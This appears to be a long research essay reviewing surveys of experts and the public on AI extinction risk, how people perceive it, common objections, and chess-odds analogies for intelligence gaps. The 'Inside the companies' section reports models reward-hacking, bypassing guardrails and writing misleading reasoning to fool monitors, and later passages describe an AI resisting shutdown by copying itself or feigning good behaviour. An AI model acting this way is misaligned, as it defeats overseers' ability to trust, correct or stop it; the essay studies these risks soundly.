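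O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, whose dangers come from the way people use it. That seems right for most of their respondents, but 3.4% is a narrow count of those who worry about AI itself getting out of hand. O'Donovan and colleagues put answers about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) under separate headings. All five figures add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall under up to three headings. On this broader count, the worry about AI itself is about as common as the worry about malicious use.

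The result is also consistent with the 5% median. A danger can be far too large to ignore without ranking first, as with the polls that let people pick only one cause of extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally to the AI Impacts surveys because they think researchers shouldn't be asked for such probabilities at all. They argue that the question treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, arguing that the number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Her own article shows how easily such numbers are misreported. Hubinger had said "within the next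 decade", but a few lines later Shendruk gives his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends asking for them. The surveys showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to what people had often assumed. She adds that governments act on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know it.

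She also doesn't think that researchers who say 5% really mean something tiny, though members of the public in the lightning experiment may have. Someone thinking of one chance in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many researchers gave 10% or 50%. If a little thought about small probabilities made estimates fall sharply, researchers who had thought hard about the subject should give lower numbers than the rest, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

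Grace's defence supports a limited use of the surveys. They are good evidence that ordinary AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence that the true chance is 5%. The criticism that they hide disagreement is weaker, because a mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high answers. However, the numbers don't show why respondents answered as they did.

### Tools and agents

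Field looked for those reasons and found that the experts' opinions clustered around two outlooks. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the danger. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

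The two groups also differed in what they had read. Field asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this idea well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

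Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than from rejecting them. His results are consistent with this but give it little support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most recruited through a single fellowship. They knew the ideas and were worried, so they alone could produce much of the correlation.

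Field's survey also included a small test of his suggestion. Each expert read one of four texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, with no clear difference between the texts. Only 87 people got beyond this part, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance of the arguments were the main reason experts were calm, a good summary should have changed their opinions more.

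These experts also don't divide neatly into two camps. Most of the correlations between beliefs were modest, and many people held some views from each side. The safety researchers were the clear exception. Their average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers chose their work at least partly because they take the danger seriously, so polls of them will always show a high level of concern.

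### Putting the same questions to forecasters

None of these surveys can show who is right, but a panel set up by the Forecasting Research Institute might eventually help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), the second round ran from August to September 2025 and included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. "Expert" has yet another meaning here, since only 63 of the experts were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

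The panel mostly forecasts events that people can check. In the second round, participants estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. Because the panel recorded its forecasts a year earlier, anyone can compare how seriously the three groups took the possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a later round, in which participants forecast how far AI would speed up AI research itself. Some experts expect this speedup to produce an explosion in capabilities, so the answers bear on the first step of the argument for AI risk.

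An earlier project by the institute suggests that experts won't necessarily win such comparisons. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for a tournament on long-term dangers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their predictions on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. That result combines all four subjects and covers only a few years, so it can't show whose estimate of extinction by 2100 is better.

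### Inside the companies

Pew and AI Impacts questioned their experts before the events of 2026, and few of those experts can have worked with the most advanced systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes people much closer to those systems. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

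The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to get the reward, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

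The employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so has drawbacks. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

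This is strong evidence that some of the people who build the systems are seriously alarmed, but it doesn't show how common the alarm is. "Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Fearing that a model isn't safe to release is also different from fearing extinction. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which would matter a great deal if someone had measured it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported a more explicit warning from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

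Concern among researchers outside these companies may also have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of American adults chose one of those two options. The questions differed, but most of the experts and most of the public now seem to want AI development to slow or stop.

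### Why the groups differ

Some of the apparent disagreement between experts and the public comes from comparing answers to different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and others which found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. A scientist who sees both will seem optimistic in a survey about benefits and pessimistic in one about catastrophe. The British public and the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed on the three most widely expected harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed mainly over the benefits, with 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of the researchers thinking AI could have no positive effect on people's lives.

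Different questions can't explain Pew's result, though, because both groups answered the same one. Another possible explanation is that experts know more about AI. In 2024, 98% of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, against 33% of the public, and 51% thought AI could drive better than a professional driver, against 19%. Among people who had used chatbots, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found them extremely or very helpful. Experience with a useful tool could well make someone hopeful, but people who know more about AI aren't always more hopeful. Field's experts were more worried if they knew the safety arguments, and the employees Mills describes know the newest models best. Experts also disagree with one another despite their shared knowledge. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expected a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is more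 than two thirds as large as the gap between experts and the public.

Another possible explanation is self-interest, since the experts earn their living from AI. The best evidence for this is a split within Pew's sample. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about the same as the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks. However, people in industry may know something reassuring about how companies behave. Self-interest also doesn't explain the views of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers make money by releasing models. Safety researchers have their own interest, because their funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously.

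Distrust probably explains only a small part of why the public is gloomier than the experts. In Pew's figures, the two groups differed by only 4 percentage points in their lack of confidence in companies and by 9 points in their lack of confidence in the government to regulate AI, far less than the 39-point gap over AI's effect on the country. A feeling of powerlessness may matter more. Among the public, 59% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 46% of the experts, and the experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the amount of control they had.

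The experts in these surveys are self-selected in two ways. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, so experts may have been optimists before they became experts. And most of the experts researchers contact never answer, as the table shows.

| Survey | Whom the researchers invited | Invited | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, living in the United States | 7,933 | 1,013 (13%) |
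| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues, worldwide | about 20,000 | 2,778 (about 14%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers in an online archive, worldwide | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, with some students and safety researchers | 1,090 | 111 (10%) |

The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure includes only those whose answers they analysed. Either way, the great majority of researchers invited to each survey did not take part.

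AI Impacts has done the most to check whether survey results are biased by who chooses to respond. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so worried people had no obvious reason to answer more often. It also offered payment to attract people with no interest in the subject. Grace then looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the headline figure was not due to enthusiasts for the topic. The check can't rule out every bias, because uninterested people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore the invitation.

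The audience at the Harvard book talk gives an idea of how much self-selection can affect estimates when nobody guards against it. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares found that, before the talk began, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the question told the audience to assume that nobody would rein in the companies, and two years had passed since the researchers answered.

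## How people decide whether the danger is real

Most people have a picture of what AI is before they hear any argument about AI risk. The experts in Field's study tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and non-experts' comments show much the same two pictures. People who see AI as a tool think it is dangerous only if the wrong people use it. For them, the argument for AI risk fails at its second step, because a tool has no aims that could differ from ours. That step sounds almost obvious to people who see AI as an agent.

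*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people picture AI, using millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews held in 2021 and 2023. Descriptions ranged from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". People also disagreed about whether engineers design AI systems from the top down or their abilities emerge as developers add computing power. Anyone who thinks engineers write all the rules has good reason to see AI as a tool. The interviewees all worked in AI, so the study shows which views are in circulation but gives little evidence of how many non-experts hold each one.

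Non-experts can have a vague idea of what AI is. In *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots.

Thinking of AI as a rule-follower doesn't always reassure people. In *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a Japanese survey of how the public sees AI's risks, Tanibe (2026) found that people who imagined AI as deciding by rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks. Perhaps they were thinking of a machine that applies its rules rigidly in a situation nobody planned for.

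One volunteer asked 101 people in New York and New Jersey about AI, on doorsteps and in parks. Almost everyone worried about superhuman AI becoming too powerful to control. The volunteer had the impression that many of the few enthusiasts were relaxed because they didn't believe such an AI was possible, and that they often worried too when asked to imagine it. A few people refused to discuss something they considered impossible. The volunteer had told people that companies were trying to build superhuman AI, which may have made it seem more real. But if that impression is right, some people who sound unafraid of AI doubt only that superhuman AI is possible.

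### Does an AI need feelings to seem dangerous?

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested whether how people picture AI changes how threatening it seems to them. They separated two qualities that stories about AI usually combine: autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

The participants, American adults recruited through Prolific, read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the version without autonomy, Corion cannot turn itself on and never acts independently. In the autonomous version, it turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations, and reads about wind and heat instead. When Corion is described as sentient, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general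 might be, for example to future generations, and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher with autonomy | No effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher with sentience | Higher with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Higher with autonomy, no effect of sentience | Lower with sentience, no effect of autonomy |
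| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Higher with autonomy, no effect of sentience | No effect of either |

Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful in every experiment. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first, and in the largest, autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in answers. A large effect would have been surprising, though, because Corion did nothing worse than neglect its calculations and the questions were about all AI.

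The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, AI seemed more harmful to people who read that Corion had feelings, but they also assumed, without being told, that it could make its own decisions. That assumption may explain their worry. In the third and fourth experiments, participants were told separately whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful.

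Many people believe that an AI with feelings would be more dangerous. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

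The argument for AI risk depends on an AI pursuing aims, whether or not it feels anything. So people who dismiss the danger because they think a computer can't be conscious haven't answered the argument. People who fear AI because they expect it to resent us also mistakenly assume that the danger depends on feelings.

### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists studied how people judge dangerous technologies long before chatbots existed. According to *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, experts judge a hazard mainly by estimated deaths, while laypeople also consider whether it could become a catastrophe, whether anyone can control it, and whether it threatens future generations. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues grouped these concerns into two dimensions. "Dread risk" covers fear, catastrophic potential, and an unfair split between those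 who benefit and those who bear the risk. "Unknown risk" covers how new a hazard is, how hard it is to observe, and how delayed its harm is.

Extinction by a superintelligence would seem to score high on both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) calls AI a typical case of high novelty and low perceived controllability, though it bases this on theory, not measurement. A chatbot on someone's phone is different because they chose to install it, use it every day and can close it at any time. How much people dread "AI" may therefore depend on which of the two they have in mind.

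*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy. People rated how risky each one was and scored it on nine other scales, such as whether it was new or old and whether they could think about it calmly. This is the largest set of such ratings, and the nine scales together explained about 82% of the differences in perceived risk.

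Most of that came from a single dimension close to dread. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation in the nine scales than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness correlated with dread at least as strongly as with the supposed "unknown" dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), which examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, also found that Slovic's two dimensions don't always fit. For half of these risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. That could matter for AI, because so much of the argument about it is about control.

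The ratings in Hussain and colleagues' study are averages, so they explain why nuclear energy seems riskier than another hazard, but not why one person fears AI and their neighbour doesn't. Dread and perceived risk may also be too similar for one to explain the other, since people who call something fatal and dreadful are likely to call it risky too.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of fear, fear should fade as people get used to AI. These results give no sign of that, though one year is a short test. Tanibe did find that people who felt familiar with AI were more willing to let developers use their data.

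### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* is the most direct evidence of why people reject AI risk. In 2023 the group asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, counting some explanations under more than one.

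| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical objection |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not dangerous at present |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
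| Science fiction | 2.9% | The idea comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The most common objection is that other dangers deserve more attention, a comparison encouraged by the statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war. This objection is compatible with believing that the danger from AI is real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could still disagree with the statement for this reason. Younger people disagreed for this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%), and many of the comments mentioned climate change.

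Few people raised the objections one might expect to hear first. About 30 of the 342 said that people would control AI, and about 10 mentioned science fiction. The answers were short and unprompted, so people may have held objections they didn't write down.

Much less is known about why people accept the risk. Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments from people who agreed with the statement, and many of those comments just repeated that AI was risky. The group also warns that stated reasons may be rationalizations. A person may dislike the idea of AI risk and then look for an objection, in which case answering the objection won't change their mind.

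### A general attitude to AI

A survey by the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, gives some support to the idea that feelings about AI come first. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from job losses and deepfakes to autonomous weapons and superintelligence, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48.

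The study also used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many answers. One factor dominated, accounting for about half of the variation. This largely repeats the finding that the answers correlate with each other. If every pair of 16 answers correlates at 0.48, the main factor accounts for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 of the variation, or about 51%.

The factor suggests that people who say they worry about superintelligence are partly expressing how they feel about AI as a whole. Someone who is angry about deepfakes and job losses may also report high worry about superintelligence without having thought much about it. Other research on technology is consistent with this. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to consider useful technologies safe and risky ones less beneficial, and *Latent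 Profiles of AI Risk Perception* notes that people who fear one technology tend to fear others.

The general attitude leaves a lot unexplained, though, because a correlation of 0.48 means one concern accounts for only about 23% of the variation in another. Some of that overlap may come from answering style, since all 16 questions used the same scale and someone who tends to pick high numbers would seem worried about everything. People can also have a good reason to worry about many things at once. Anyone who believes companies release AI before they can control it should be concerned about scams, weapons and superintelligence.

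*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites growing evidence that people often see both high benefits and high risks in AI, so their attitudes are not always simply for or against it. Belief in extinction risk can also change when general views of AI barely do. In 2026, more Americans began to name AI as a possible cause of extinction, while general views of AI hardly changed.

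Superintelligence ranked 13th among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey, below students passing off AI's work as their own. The average answer was still above "somewhat concerned", and the differences in the middle of the ranking were too small to be reliable.

People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict their concern. The half of participants who read a longer description of each danger, with examples, were only 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Field's experts, those who knew more about AI safety ideas did worry more, but a person can know a lot about using AI without having come across those ideas.

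### "It sounds like science fiction"

A person can arrive at a good objection through a mere feeling, so the common grounds for dismissing AI risk still need an answer.

Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that people fear AI because fiction and culture have conditioned them to, not because they have assessed the risk rationally. If so, public fear is poor evidence of danger, because people would be afraid whether or not AI was dangerous. But the argument for AI risk doesn't rely on public fear, so the objection doesn't address any of its three steps.

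*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Its example is viruses, which people could hardly have imagined before modern medicine but which later made biological warfare a real risk. The example benefits from hindsight, and many strange ideas about the future have turned out wrong, but it does show that strangeness alone is a weak reason to dismiss a threat.

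### "We can switch it off"

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents, who admitted not fully understanding AI, asked why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". This is a good question for many of today's systems, because their operators know which computers the systems run on and can stop them.

The usual reply is that the AI would have a reason to resist being turned off. In the Clearer Thinking survey's example, an AI told to make as much money as possible would make less if anyone stopped it. The AI would also need a way to resist, which it might get by copying itself to other computers or by behaving well until people depend on it too much to turn it off. Whether it could do this depends partly on how much power superior intelligence brings.

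People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can use an off switch, and OpenAI took months to discover and disclose some of its incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample to the view, held by two respondents, that AI would need a body to do harm.

Other respondents thought that an AI can do only what people program it to do. That describes traditional software fairly well, but not systems that developers train. One respondent saw companies' filtering of illegal and sexual content as proof that they control their AI. The filters do give companies some control, but companies need them only because the models can produce unwanted content.

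### "They said that in 1984"

Another respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". A failed prediction is a good reason to have less trust in the person who made it, especially if they gave a date, but it is weaker evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

Suppose someone in 1984 thought it equally likely that AI posed no danger and that it had a 1% chance of causing disaster each year. The chance of 39 years passing without disaster would be 100% on the first view and about 68% (0.99^39) on the second. After 39 safe years, this person should lower the probability of the second view from 50% to about 40%, which is 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 1). They should be a little less worried, but still unsure whether AI is dangerous.

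Even that gives the years without a disaster too much weight, because the argument is about AI that is more capable than people, and no such AI existed in 1984. Those decades provide about as much evidence about superintelligence as a century without aircraft provides about the safety of flying.

People who judge extinction warnings by their record will find only false alarms, however large the danger was, because nobody would be left to look back if a warning had proved correct. Smaller disasters and near misses are a better guide because people survive to record them.

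### "Not yet"

Some respondents judged the danger by the AI available to them. One complained in 2023 that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even transcribe a text message reliably. Three years later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the products of 2023 were a poor guide to what AI would soon do.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list "exponential growth bias" among the barriers to taking extinction seriously. People with this bias underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. If an AI had 1% of some dangerous ability and that share doubled every year, it would have only 16% after four years but would pass 100% during the seventh. "Fizzlers" dispute that AI's abilities will keep growing like this, so a person can understand exponential growth and still not expect it here.

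Rethink Priorities noticed many respondents concluding that we needn't worry about AI now because it isn't dangerous now. That follows only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if people could deal with the problem quickly once it appeared. Someone who thinks a worldwide agreement on AI would take ten years to negotiate can put off worrying only if they are confident that the danger is more than ten years away.

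## The intuition that the smarter side wins

A person can come to fear AI without ever considering whether its aims would differ from ours. Most people have lost to someone abler than themselves, at a game or in a negotiation, and remember how little they could do about it. The inference from that experience to AI risk has three steps:

1. I lose to people who are abler than I am.
2. The gap between a superintelligence and humanity would be larger than the gap between those people and me.
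3. So humanity would lose to a superintelligence.

The first step is true of most people, at least in activities where the other person is more able. The second is nearly true by definition, but that definition compares a superintelligence with one human at a time, and humanity is eight billion people with governments, armies and libraries. There is also a gap between the two steps and the conclusion. A grandmaster will beat a novice at chess only if they play each other, and likewise the conclusion follows only if humanity and a superintelligence compete, which neither step establishes.

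### Gorillas and a second species

In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) calls the problem of creating something more intelligent than one's own species "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas created such a species millions of years ago, when they gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell notes in his book *Human Compatible* that they did it by accident.

The comparison with gorillas shows how a more capable species can endanger another without hating it. People clear forests for farms and mines, and gorillas happen to live there. The comparison fits AI less well because gorillas had no influence over how human brains developed, while people choose how to train an AI, when to release it and whether to build it at all.

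Russell describes a "queasy feeling" about making something smarter than one's own species, but he thinks the only remedy for such a general worry is to stop doing AI, which he doesn't want to do. So instead of resting his case on the comparison with gorillas, he looks for a more specific problem. He finds it in the fixed objectives that engineers give machines, because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off. He would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is a sign that it is doing something wrong.

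A machine of this kind could be far more intelligent than its owner and still defer to its owner. Russell expects the difficulties with the design to take a long time to solve. But if such a machine is possible at all, a gap in intelligence isn't enough to make the less intelligent side lose.

A related argument treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, as a second species. *AGI safety from first principles* starts from the fact that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those tasks and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The report acknowledges that this short version relies on vague concepts and intuitions, and replaces it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent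 than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. It gives this outcome a "significant chance" if there is no concerted effort to prevent it.

Only one of those four claims is about how intelligent the AIs are. A person who feels outmatched has in effect accepted that claim and treated the feeling as evidence for the other three.

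Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, likes the second species argument and often uses it when he has only two sentences. In his summary, the premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic". The conclusion follows in a loose sense, since it is reasonable to be scared of something powerful before knowing what it will do, but the argument doesn't help estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

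A large gap in intelligence can be a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, compares people asking what a superintelligence would do to ants five million years ago asking what humans might do to their anthills in 2025. The ants could not have known that people would destroy some anthills, ignore most and keep a few in glass cases for children. Someone who believes a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants should be unsure about its aims as well as its methods.

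### Measuring the gap in chess

Chess is a popular example because players can measure how outmatched they are. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks the reader to imagine playing the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. A novice can be sure of losing to Carlsen without knowing which move will win him the game. Anyone who could foresee that move would be about as good as Carlsen.

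This partly answers the complaint that the argument for AI risk leaves out how the catastrophe would happen. The reasoning works for Carlsen because we already know that he is playing and wants to win.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns a difference in rating into an expected score. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

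1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/11, or about 9%. For 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1%. Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's odds by ten. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts a grandmaster at about 2,500 and AlphaZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind, at about 3,500. A gap of 1,000 points gives the grandmaster 0.3%, or about one point in 317 games.

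Most people would lose every game to either of them, so they cannot feel those 1,000 points. Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* illustrates this with Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the "top tier", where nobody is really better than anyone else. When an International Master visits, Humman puts his chance of winning at 40%. A young woman called Tessa points out that he would need a rating of 2,330 to have that chance against a player rated 2,400, which agrees with the formula.

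Humman loses, but he thinks the game was close until the master took his last rook, and he blames luck. The only advantage he sees in the master is speed, because the master was playing two other games at the same time. He then proposes that they play as a team, so each can cover the other's weaknesses. Later he uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be smarter than a human. Tiny robots kill him and Tessa while they are still talking.

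Humman's mistake is believable. A player judges a move by the considerations he can see, so a better player's reasons may look like luck or go unnoticed. But readers of the story already accept that Humman's opponent is better. There is no rating list for general intelligence that extends above the best humans, and a person who can't see the higher levels can't tell how many there are. Several readers complained that Humman was a caricature, while another thought his reasoning was close to that of real experts at AI companies.

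### Starting without a queen

Chess players of unequal strength have long evened up a game by having the stronger one start without a piece, which they call giving odds. These games are one way to test whether resources can make up for a lack of skill.

The essay that compares AlphaZero with a grandmaster predicts that the grandmaster would almost always win if AlphaZero played without a queen. It uses grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so losing the queen should reduce AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to about 1,500. A grandmaster would then score 99.7% against it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* states that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

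In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur describes trying something similar against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The amateur won easily with an extra queen by trading off the other pieces, won two games out of four with two extra bishops, and lost badly with an extra rook.

A response to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objects that Stockfish is poorly suited to such games. Ordinary engines choose the best move against perfect play. When an engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for preferring one that sets a trap. Developers have since built engines designed to play against strong but fallible humans, and these do much better. The table gives results for several versions of one such engine, Leela Chess Zero.

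| Leela started without | Opponent | Pace | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 17 strong players at a Jerusalem event | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14 to 2 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |
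| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 20 to 14 |

Kaufman, who helps run these engines on his home computers, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, was surprised to lose the rook match. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up a queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong won the prize after a losing first day, and that none of the other masters and grandmasters who tried reached an even score.

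The Jerusalem games are the best test of skill against resources, because the humans had prize money at stake and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the players' average rating as 2,166. Leela played without one of its rooks and scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to an advantage of 155 points, which puts its level of play at about 2,321. This estimate may be slightly low, since many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, whose ratings often lag behind their ability.

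Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would have an even match in classical chess against a top engine that starts without one of its rooks. If the engine's full strength is about 3,500, that player would normally score about 0.2%. The extra rook raises this to 50%, so resources can offset a huge difference in skill.

The players still had to use the extra rook well. Nobody won a rook-odds game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90% or more. Leela kept positions complicated, gradually reduced its disadvantage and won after the human overlooked something.

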